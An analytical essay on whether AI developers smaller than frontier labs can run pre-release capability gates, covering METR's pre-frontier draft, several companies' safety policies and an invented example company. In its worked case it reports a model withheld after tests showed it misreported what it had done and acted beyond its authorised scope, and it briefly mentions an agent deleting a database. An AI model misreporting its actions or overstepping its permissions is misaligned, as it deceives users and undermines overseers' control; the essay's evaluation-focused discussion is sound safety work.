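# Can Organisations Smaller Than the Frontier AI Labs Run a Capability Gate Before Release?

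## What a capability gate is, and which organisations are below frontier scale

AI developers commonly test their models before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Some have also written down in advance what they will do if a test finds such an ability. A capability gate is a rule of this kind, under which the developer does not release a model (or train it further, or use it internally) if tests show a specified ability and the matching safeguards are not in place. The resulting delay, called a pause, lasts until the safeguards are ready or the developer drops the release.

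The practice comes from frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first such policy into effect that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares that policy with the eleven that followed. Far more organisations train, modify or deploy models at a smaller scale, but few researchers have asked whether they could run a gate. Much of the evidence therefore comes from frontier labs or other industries and applies only partly to smaller organisations.

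### The four parts of a gate

A gate consists of a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, and a decision by someone with the authority to stop the release. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, shows how these parts work together in the case of biological weapons.

The capability threshold is the stated level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Help counts only if it goes beyond what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Meta instead asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is closer to measuring marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.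 The choice of baseline matters for developers behind the frontier. A mid-sized developer's model can cross a threshold based on 2021 tools even when stronger models are already on sale, but it may never cross one based on today's tools, because each new frontier release raises that baseline.

The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model could help cause severe harm. It can be a set of expert questions, a simulated cyberattack, or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic, for example, ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time to find the most a model can do. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software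 it has. It still treats the score as a lower bound, because users may later find better techniques. A low score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless. Some developers first run a proxy test, a cheap public benchmark that indicates whether the model is far enough below the threshold to skip the more expensive tests.

The safeguard is what the developer must have in place once a model reaches the threshold. Typical measures include refusal training, filters that block dangerous answers, user vetting, and security against theft of the weights (the trained parameters that make up the model). Measures applied at deployment work only while the developer holds the weights, according to METR, and this condition affects many smaller developers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot undo the release.

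The decision belongs to whoever has stop authority, the recognised power to block a release over commercial objections. Stop authority is a weak point even at companies with plenty of money and staff. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final choice and may accept the remaining risk. The seven outside experts who graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

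When all four parts work, the developer usually releases the model with extra protections. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that their tests could not rule out that certain models could help with biological weapons, and each added stronger security, access controls and monitoring to those models.

A gate can block a model's release, its internal use or its further training. A gate on internal use stops a company's own staff and automated systems from working with the model. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, describes a "blocking alignment evaluation" that a model must pass before internal use. A gate on further training is the most drastic. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, a level above "High", until it has specified adequate safeguards. G42, a technology group in Abu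 Dhabi, must similarly pause work on a model's capabilities if it cannot secure the model's weights to the necessary level.

### A worked case: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters dispatch, gives the date, and Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reprints the Journal's article. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. The model was less "lazy" and better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but in tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want of it) it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas.

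One was deception, in that GPT-6.1 Astra did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's own evaluations had shown that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope more reliably than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6.1 Astra could do worse than GPT-6 Astra on this measure without being worse than older models that customers already use.

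The decision stopped only the release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quoted another passage of the Journal's report, according to which OpenAI hopes to put the same base model (the model before the later training that shapes its behaviour) through more rounds of reinforcement learning and build future GPT-6 models from it. He also noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision on television as the normal course of business. OpenAI had separately paused training on its most capable models a week earlier, after a security lapse, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of them.

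Outsiders can see only some of the four parts in this case. The tests and the outcome are clear enough, but the threshold is not. In remarks carried by the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the bar for shipping to users is extremely high, but she gave no figure. It is therefore hard to tell whether OpenAI applied a rule it had fixed in advance or made a judgement on the day. If it made a judgement, the episode shows that the company was willing to stop a release, which is not quite the same as having a gate.

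GPT-6.1 Astra also failed because of its behaviour, not because of a dangerous ability. GPT-6 Astra was a more typical case. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed that release to add safety testing once it saw that the model's cyber abilities could reach the Critical threshold. The practice is therefore broader than the name "capability gate" suggests, and at least one written policy reflects this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made it a condition of deployment that a model lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark of honesty, which is a very loose limit but a numerical one. Behavioural gates may also suit smaller organisations well, since checking whether a model reports its own actions truthfully doesn't require a biologist or a team of hackers.

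### How many companies have such a policy

In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted at least twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, more than double the number at the start of that year. The count does not seem to have changed much since. Stelling, Murray and colleagues still worked with twelve in the March 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

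Twenty companies have promised to publish such a policy by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a May 2024 summit in Seoul. According to METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had not published one by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Most of the six train models that trail the frontier labs'. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and it told Mistral to publish a full one.

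A company can also have a policy without having a gate. METR broke the twelve documents down into common elements. All twelve include some deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but those from outside the largest labs often lack other elements. The table shows METR's findings for five companies that train models but are not frontier labs: Magic, a start-up that builds coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42; Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses; and the chip maker NVIDIA.

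| Company | Capability thresholds | Commitment to full elicitation | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | No |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | No | Yes |

Only G42's policy has the whole set. Naver's allows for withholding a system but has no threshold for doing so, and Cohere's has neither a threshold nor a condition for stopping. These findings describe the documents as of December 2025, and a company may well do more or less than it has written down. The frontier labs' documents have changed. Anthropic's policy has moved from version 2.2, which METR used, to version 3.4, and the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

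### Four kinds of smaller organisation

"Smaller" here means below frontier-lab scale in AI, whatever the size of the wider business, so it includes large companies such as NVIDIA and Naver. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, offers one way to draw the line. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" as a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic, which supported the law, praised it for sparing smaller companies that burden. A gate is therefore largely voluntary for California developers below the line, though METR's *Published company policies* points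 to an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers.

Organisations below frontier scale differ most in what they control, and this determines which parts of a capability gate they can run.

Developers that train their own general models, such as Cohere, Magic or Mistral, have the most control because they choose the training data, hold the weights and decide who gets access. In principle they can do everything a frontier lab does, but they lack the money and specialists. Many of them also publish their weights, which gives up most of their safeguards, so their gate consists almost entirely of the decision to release. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to hold up better, but developers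 have to do that before they have a finished model to test.

Groups that fine-tune open-weight models take someone else's model and train it further on their own data. They control that data, their modified copy of the weights, and whether to publish the copy, but not the original training data or the original model, which stays available whatever they decide. A gate can govern only what the modification adds, which can be more than the group intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A group that tests only the skill it meant to improve would miss this.

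Makers of specialised models include academic laboratories and companies whose systems work on biological data, for instance by proposing new proteins. Like general developers, they control their training data and weights, but they usually need far less computing power, so their models tend to fall well below a legal threshold of 10^26 operations. Computing power is a poor guide to the danger of a model built for one sensitive field. Tests for specialised models are also less mature. G42, which names biological design tools in its policy, acknowledges that there is less earlier research on evaluating them and reducing their risks.

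Deployers build products on a model that another organisation trained. A typical deployer adds a customer-service agent or a coding assistant to its software. It normally doesn't control the model's weights or training data, and it may have little say in the supplier's updates to the model. It does control the instructions the model receives, the tools the model can use, who can use the product, and the filters on inputs and outputs. It can also require a person to confirm an action before the model takes it. It can refuse to launch a product or switch on a feature, but it cannot keep the underlying model off the market.

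For all four kinds of organisation, the question is which parts of a gate they can still run with fewer staff, less money and less independence. A threshold is easy to copy from a frontier lab's published policy. Tests need expertise and computing time, which an organisation might buy or borrow from a third-party evaluator, a body independent of the developer that tests models or checks safety practices. Safeguards depend on keeping control of the weights or of the product. Stop authority requires someone who can refuse a release, even in a firm where the founder may be both chief executive and main shareholder and may have promised the launch date.

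## The view that a small gate can work: cheap tests first, costly tests only when needed

A small developer can't test every model the way a frontier lab does, but it may not have to. On the most hopeful view, a developer well behind the frontier needs only cheap public benchmarks for now, plus a commitment to run the expensive tests if its scores get high enough. It would pay for an uplift study only if its models became good enough to need one, which may never happen.

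METR has worked this idea out in detail in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a short draft policy with blanks for a company to fill in. The draft is undated, but it cites a Carnegie Endowment paper from December 2024 and was online by April 2025, so METR must have finished this version between those dates. METR describes its example drafts as illustrations, not recommendations.

### How the two tiers work

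The draft has a cheap tier, the "Pre-Frontier Measures", and an expensive one, the "Frontier Measures". A company in the cheap tier may treat its model as safe to develop and release as long as three conditions hold. "Safe" refers only to catastrophic risk, which METR suggests defining as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

One condition is that the model stays below a general capability threshold, which means scoring below a set limit on each of several broad public benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming. The developer sets these limits somewhat below the best scores of early 2024.

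Another is that it stays below the "pre-hazard thresholds", which are scores on proxy tests closer to the actual dangers. Questions about laboratory protocols test for risks from biological and chemical weapons, finding software flaws tests for cyberattacks, and harder programming tasks test for the automation of AI research. METR worries about this last danger because AI that improves AI could outpace safety work. The developer sets the thresholds well below the scores of human experts and leading models, to leave a margin for error because the tests are crude.

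The remaining condition is that the developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences. This excludes biological models from the cheap tier whatever their scores, and METR notes that they may need tests beyond those in the draft. The condition is harder to apply to a group that fine-tunes a general model on other data, such as medical records. METR's only example is sequence data, and it compares the amount with that in a typical language model's training data, so such a group would have to decide for itself what counts and write down its answer beforehand.

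If any one condition fails, the Frontier Measures take effect immediately, without anyone first weighing the failed score against the others. A designated person or team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company.

This could catch a small company unprepared, so the draft also includes forecasting. The developer fits scaling laws, which are curves relating a model's scores to the computing power used to train it, and estimates how much more computing power it would take for its models to cross a threshold. The responsible team shares these forecasts with the staff, and the company discusses its scores and forecasts with the outside auditor every three to six months. Forecasting may be the most useful part of the scheme for a small firm, since it could give months of notice that the firm will need biologists, better security or a partner.

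Even the cheap tier costs something. Besides the auditor, METR asks for serious elicitation if the company chooses benchmarks on which the model acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The developer should try several kinds of supporting software, train the model to use tools, and read the transcripts to see whether the model failed for a trivial reason.

In the expensive tier, the company looks for tasks that a model would need to master before it could do something dangerous, and tries to show that its own model cannot do them. It must make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the weights might, including fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks. An internal committee and an outside organisation then review the results and decide which abilities they can rule out.

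The company runs this process on the first model to cross a threshold, and again on any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it examined. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The company also repeats the process at least every six months, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model after its main training. According to METR, Anthropic used the same two intervals in the 2025 version of its policy, so a pre-frontier company that enters this tier has to test as often as a frontier lab did under that policy.

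There are three rules for stopping:

- The company may not develop a model further than an approved "safety case" allows. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the next round of training will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections.
- It may not deploy a model until it has confirmed that its security matches the model's capabilities.
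- If it cannot confirm this within four weeks of starting the tests, it must halt further frontier development until it can.

One named person is primarily responsible for making sure that the tests happen, that the testers make an honest effort to find what the model can do, and that the protections keep up with its capabilities. This person may not be able to stop a release in a small firm, and the draft leaves that problem mostly to the unnamed committee and outside organisation.

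These rules are stricter in practice for developers of open-weight models. A company whose model might help with biological weapons must be able to stop most cybercriminals and insiders from stealing the weights, which is impossible once it has published them. If an open-weight developer reaches the expensive tier of tests and cannot rule out this ability, it must keep the weights private or cancel the release.

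### An invented company fills in the blanks

METR's draft leaves every threshold blank and lists the scores of well-known models and human experts as a guide. Suppose a company of thirty people trains its own general model and wants to use the draft. The reference scores below are METR's, and everything to their right is invented for this example.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Reference score | Company's threshold | First model | Same model after reasoning training |
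|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 71% | 73% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 39.0% (GPT-4o) | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 65% | 52% | **78%** |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 91.0% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory protocols | 57.4% (GPT-4o), 79% (human expert) | 45% | 38% | 42% |
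| BioLP-Bench | Biological laboratory protocols | 20% (GPT-4o), 38.4% (average expert) | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| eyeballvul | Flaws in real software | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Harder programming problems | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% | 24% | **44%** |

The first model scores below all eight thresholds and has had no special training in biology, so the company needs only the cheap tests. It can publish the scores and release the model.

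The forecast is also reassuring. Suppose the company had trained two smaller versions, each with a quarter of the computing power of the next one up, and the three models scored 16%, 20% and 24% on LiveCodeBench. If each fourfold increase in computing power kept adding four points, the company would need four more increases to reach its threshold of 40%. That would take 256 times the computing power of its current model (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), which a firm of thirty people is unlikely to buy soon.

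Then the company gives the same model some extra training in step-by-step reasoning, at a small fraction of the original cost. Its scores on factual questions and laboratory protocols barely change, but it exceeds the thresholds for mathematics and LiveCodeBench. The forecast did not predict this because it was based only on the computing power used in the main training run. METR's six-month rule is meant to catch such improvements, but it belongs to the expensive tier. In the cheap tier, the company catches them only because it reruns its benchmarks before each release.

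The company is now in the expensive tier. Within four weeks it must confirm that its security is adequate or stop development, and it needs an outside organisation to approve its reasoning. The mathematics score alone would have been enough to put it there, even though skill at competition mathematics is hardly dangerous in itself. METR has a defensible reason for such a blunt rule: strong general ability may bring dangerous abilities that the proxy tests miss. Still, a company in this position may well feel that it triggered these requirements by accident.

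### Borrowing another model's test results

The company may not have to run every expensive test, because METR's draft allows a shortcut. A developer can sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of another model that someone has already tested. I'll call this the comparison argument, and it is the main economy in the whole approach. It goes like this:

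1. Evaluators tested a stronger model thoroughly, published the results, and found that it lacked the ability.
2. A model needs a certain level of general skill to have that ability, and ordinary benchmarks measure this skill reasonably well.
3. The company's model scores lower than the stronger model on those benchmarks.
4. The company's model therefore very probably lacks the ability too.

This way, a small developer can reuse work that a frontier lab has already done. The cheap tier relies on similar reasoning, since it treats a model as safe if it is clearly weaker than the leading models of early 2024.

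The invented company could try the argument for biological weapons. GPT-4o is an awkward comparison because the company's model now beats it at mathematics. The more capable o1-preview scored 73.1% on ProtocolQA, compared with 42% for the company's model. According to METR's comparison of company policies, OpenAI rated o1-preview's biological risk as "medium" because the model could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. If the company's threshold concerns help for people without expertise, and its model is also weaker than o1-preview on the general benchmarks, the company could begin to argue that an uplift study is unnecessary. It would still need a separate case for cyberattacks and AI research, where its model's large improvement in programming matters more.

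The example also shows a limit of this approach, which is that a company needs a comparison model stronger than its own, and evaluators are less likely to have cleared stronger models. OpenAI had already found cause for concern in o1-preview. It later judged that its deep research system, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so a company could not use that system to show that its own model was harmless.

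The argument can also go wrong if the company tests its own model less carefully than others tested the comparison model. METR's figures for ProtocolQA use "consensus@32", in which the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer counts. A company that lets its model answer only once will usually get a lower score, and could mistake the difference in method for a difference in ability. A model that refuses some of the questions will also look weaker than it is. Both problems make the model seem safer than it is. But if the test questions have leaked into the training data, the score will be too high, and the company pays for further tests it did not need.

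Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. It holds only if the two models have similar strengths and weaknesses, and a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject can be poor at most things and excellent at one. METR handles the worst case by excluding models with special biological training from the cheap tier, but it has no matching exclusion for cyberattacks. A small company that trains a model specifically to find software flaws has to rely on eyeballvul or a similar benchmark to find out how capable the model is.

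G42 has turned the comparison argument into a standing rule. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside organisation's model "evaluated to be definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. It runs in-depth tests only when the preliminary ones cannot rule out a dangerous ability. G42 also says it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which matters for the comparison because an English benchmark could understate what such a model can do.

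The word "definitively" is important because G42's public summary of the framework describes its lowest security level as suitable for models that may be candidates for open-source release. A model that passes by presumption could therefore be released for public download without in-depth testing, and G42 could not take the weights back if the comparison was wrong. I think the shortcut is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the company can add a filter or withdraw access later, but an open-weight release should require a much larger gap between the two models.

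### Thresholds go out of date

METR describes its general threshold in terms of the frontier of early 2024, although some of the reference scores come from models released later that year, such as o1. A company filling in the blanks today would be comparing its model with systems about two years old. Judging by the reference scores, it would probably struggle to qualify for the cheap tier, though that depends partly on the numbers it chose.

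GPT-4o scored 57.4% on ProtocolQA, and o1-preview, released only months later, scored 73.1% when measured the same way. On BioLP-Bench, GPT-4o scored 20% and o1 scored 33%, close to the average expert's 38.4%. If leading models improved that much within a year, the methods behind the improvement have had plenty of time to reach smaller developers.

Scores don't rise this quickly on every benchmark. On SimpleQA, o1 scored 42.6%, only slightly above GPT-4o's 39.0%, while the smaller o1-mini scored 7.6%. Small models may stay below a factual-knowledge threshold for a long time because they have less room to store facts. On the software-flaw benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 13.1% was even slightly below that of the older Claude 3 Opus.

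The slow-ageing benchmarks don't help the small developer, because a model has to be below every threshold to stay in the cheap tier. The fastest-ageing benchmark therefore decides the outcome. A model could be very poor at recalling facts and mediocre at finding software flaws, and still leave the cheap tier because it is good at mathematics. It would be surprising if a competent general model trained in 2026, even a fairly small one, stayed below all the 2024 scores. If most such models are above at least one threshold, the cheap tier is nearly empty and the draft no longer saves anyone much money.

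Outdated thresholds are safe at first, because they send harmless models for unnecessary tests but don't let dangerous ones skip testing. Later, a company that cannot pay for those tests has a strong reason to raise the thresholds or drop the policy. The draft offers some protection by requiring a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect. The company must also publish the change and keep the old versions available. But the draft doesn't require the outside auditor to agree to a new threshold.

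An honest company would also find it hard to choose the new thresholds. It could not set them just below today's best models, because the frontier labs were already unable to rule out biological risks from some of their models in 2025. Thresholds at that level would let through models that their own makers thought needed extra protection.

The company also can't raise the existing proxy thresholds very far. METR wants the pre-hazard thresholds to be significantly below human expert performance, and on BioLP-Bench o1 had already come within about five points of the average expert. A threshold above o1's score would leave almost no margin below that average. The company would need a harder benchmark, and would then have to decide what score on it indicates danger. That takes knowledge of how people make weapons or break into networks, which the cheap tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

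Supporters of the small gate answer that every small developer needs the new thresholds, but they don't each have to work them out. An expert body could decide once a year which tested models are clearly below the danger line and publish their scores for hundreds of companies to use. G42's rule already fits this arrangement, because it refers to any outside model that evaluators have cleared. When they clear a more capable model, the threshold rises without G42 having to revise it.

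Such a list would need models that are capable enough to be useful for comparison and that evaluators have tested well enough to clear. If evaluators spend most of their time on frontier models and can no longer clear them, the list will stop gaining more capable models. Small developers might benefit more from thorough tests of a few good mid-sized models than from another round of tests on the most capable ones.

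METR has not published such a list with its pre-frontier draft. Its later template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is written from the perspective of a hypothetical frontier developer and draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. So for now, a small company that adopts the older draft has to choose and update the numbers itself.

### What four companies put in their own policies

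Magic, the coding start-up, came closest to METR's design. Under its policy, if one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model substantially further or releases it to the public. If the evaluations are not ready by then, it must halt further development until they are.

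The design suits a young company because it puts off most of the work. While its models were weak, Magic could leave its tests for biological weapons unfinished. It needed only a score on a public coding benchmark, an engineering team to report that score to the board, and a commitment to stop if it fell behind on the tests. The policy also provides for private coding benchmarks and for a staff member who reports the scores to the board every quarter.

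The 50% threshold has become outdated in the way described above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on the set of LiveCodeBench problems that METR cites, so a leading model could score roughly 50% in 2024. Magic foresaw this problem, and its policy allows the company to raise the threshold if public evidence shows that models above it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Any change needs the board's approval, with input from outside security and AI safety advisers. This is a better safeguard than the one in METR's draft, though it still depends on somebody producing the evidence.

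It is unclear whether the trigger ever affected a release. LLM Reference, an online directory of models and not a very strong source, lists no dated release from Magic after LTM-2-mini in August 2024. The gap could reflect a pause, but it is equally consistent with a change of business plan or with models that weren't good enough to sell. Without published scores, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

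G42 built a more complete system around its comparison rule. It announced the framework in February 2025, after writing it with help from METR and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation (G42, 2025). It planned to introduce governance and basic security in the first six months, wider monitoring and adversarial testing in the next six, and outside collaboration and further improvements after that. Four officers sit on the governance board that oversees the framework: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. A thirty-person developer might not have any of these posts. The framework is therefore good evidence that an organisation behind the frontier can write a full gate with outside help, but much weaker evidence that a start-up could staff one.

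**Naver**'s first framework (2024) used a timetable instead of benchmark scores. The company aimed to evaluate its most capable systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and it suggested computing power as a possible indicator of performance. For misuse, the framework sorted systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards. Naver could release a general-purpose system with little need for safeguards and monitor it, but had to add safeguards first if the need was greater. It would release a system with a special purpose (its example was biochemical weaponisation) only to authorised users, or to nobody if the need for safeguards was high.

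A small organisation could copy that grid in an afternoon. But the grid has no test for deciding which box a system belongs in, so two sensible people could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Naver has since moved away from this approach. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published in July, no longer includes the three-month cycle, the sixfold rule or the box marked "do not deploy". The company now sorts its services by field of use, breadth and likely effect on people. Those with the highest risk get an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards. Naver says that checking a single model is no longer enough because its services increasingly combine several models, some its own and some from outside. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that the company has already applied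 the new review process to AI Tab, a product it unveiled in June.

This is a reasonable response to a change in Naver's business, and it doesn't show that the old tests failed. The new process is also more practical for Naver's products. But Naver still develops models, and reviewers who focus on services are less likely to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The company has also lost its clearest rule for withholding a model.

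**Cohere** never adopted a capability trigger. Cohere (2025) presents its framework as a way to help enterprises build safe and secure products, and focuses on risks that include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. Unlike many policies, it states clearly who decides on a release. The chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final authority to judge, based on the company's final tests, whether a product is safe and ready for customers. Cohere could turn this into a gate quite cheaply by setting a few benchmark scores above which the chief scientist may not approve a release without further testing.

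None of these documents describes a company pausing because of its own rule, and METR's comparison of the policies doesn't mention a case either. This is weak evidence either way, because a policy sets out what a company intends to do and would not normally record delays, and a small developer that quietly holds a model back for a month has little reason to announce it. The models may also have stayed below the thresholds, in which case the cheap tests were working as intended. A published account from one small developer, giving its scores, the threshold they crossed and what the company did next, would be more useful than several more policies.

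## The view that capability gates belong only at the frontier

If smaller developers have never paused under their own rules, the reason may be that they had nothing worth pausing for. Many people who support capability gates at frontier labs think that companies well behind the frontier don't need them. The argument goes like this:

1. A model weaker than those already available adds little marginal risk, because anyone who wants to misuse AI will choose a stronger one.
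2. A gate has a fixed cost in tests, specialists and management time, and this cost weighs most on small firms.
3. New dangers appear first in the most capable models.
4. Money, testers and regulators' attention are limited, so they should go to the frontier, and smaller organisations should not have to run gates.

The claim about cost is mostly arithmetic. A gate that costs $2 million a year (an invented figure) would take 0.2% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $10 million one. However, the claim assumes that the small firm copies a frontier lab's entire gate. METR's cheap tier of public benchmarks costs far less, so the claim is an objection to expensive tests more than to gates in general.

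The claim about new dangers is strong for general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of legislative proposals from June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Testers seeking early warning of that ability would have learned more from this one model than from dozens of weaker ones. The claim is less convincing for specialised models, since a model built for biological data may have an ability that no general model has.

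### The stronger model must be within reach

The premise about marginal risk holds only if the people who would misuse the weaker model can also get access to the stronger one and obtain its help with the harmful task, at a similar cost and with a similar risk of detection.

An attacker with an ordinary account at a frontier lab faces refusals and filters, and the lab can close the account. If a smaller developer publishes the weights of a weaker model, the same attacker can fine-tune away its refusals and run it in private.

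A made-up example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Imagine a harmful project with 100 steps:

| Model | Steps it can help with | Steps an attacker can get help with |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded frontier model | 90 | 30 |
| Best open-weight model already published | 50 | 50 |
| New open-weight model | 60 | 60 |

The new model is much weaker than the frontier model, but it helps an attacker with ten more steps than anything already available. Its developer would miss this if they looked only at the first column of numbers. If attackers could reliably bypass the frontier model's safeguards and get its help with 80 steps, the new model would add nothing by this measure.

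The better the frontier labs' safeguards work, the weaker the case for exempting everyone else, at least for open-weight releases, because a developer behind the frontier can rely less on a stronger model being available as a reason to skip its own gate.

A baseline can also rise with each release. If ten developers in turn each published a model that helped an attacker with two more steps than the last, each could truthfully say that its release added very little, but together they would have taken the attacker from 50 steps to 70. A baseline with a fixed date avoids this, which is one advantage of OpenAI's decision to measure help against the tools of 2021.

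The premise also doesn't cover accidents. If a company's coding agent deletes a customer's database, it makes no difference that another company sells a better agent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A developer can get all of these wrong with a mid-sized model, though the damage will usually be smaller. The marginal-risk argument is therefore a poor reason to skip behavioural tests such as those GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

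For misuse, the premise is plausible when a comparable or stronger model is already free to download, and doubtful when the only stronger models are guarded. Either way, a developer has to check which situation it is in before each release, even if it accepts the frontier-only view. (How dangerous the models behind the frontier actually are is a separate question.)

### Who holds the view

The UK government took an early version of this position in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes "responsible capability scaling", which is essentially a capability gate, and states that such practices are "not designed for lower capability or non-frontier AI systems". Its reason is that capabilities are the main driver of risk, so policies should be proportionate to them and should not stifle innovation.

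The sentence sets the paper's scope and doesn't report a finding that gates at smaller organisations are useless. The UK government said it was not mandating any of the practices, and it wanted small and medium-sized businesses to join the discussion. It also suggested that developers reassess risk when they fine-tune a model or give it new tools, and many smaller organisations do both.

The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under such a definition, a model stops being a frontier model once enough others overtake it, even though its abilities haven't changed. A developer could then release a new model with the same abilities without a gate.

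A supporter could reply that the world becomes better prepared in the meantime. Besides rules for developers, Anthropic proposes measures to make society more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic genes, monitoring for new outbreaks and repairing the software the internet runs on. If defenders fix the flaws a frontier model finds, a smaller company's model may be much less dangerous when it reaches the same level.

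A gate that applies only at the frontier gives everyone else a warning, but they may have only months to act on it. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The value of the warning depends on what people can do in that time. Six months is long enough to repair a web browser, but probably not to replace old software throughout a country's hospitals. Anthropic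 also admits that plans for handling a loss of control are less developed.

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026, but he still directed them at the companies building the most advanced models. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with his company's proposals, he compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government would have the power to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

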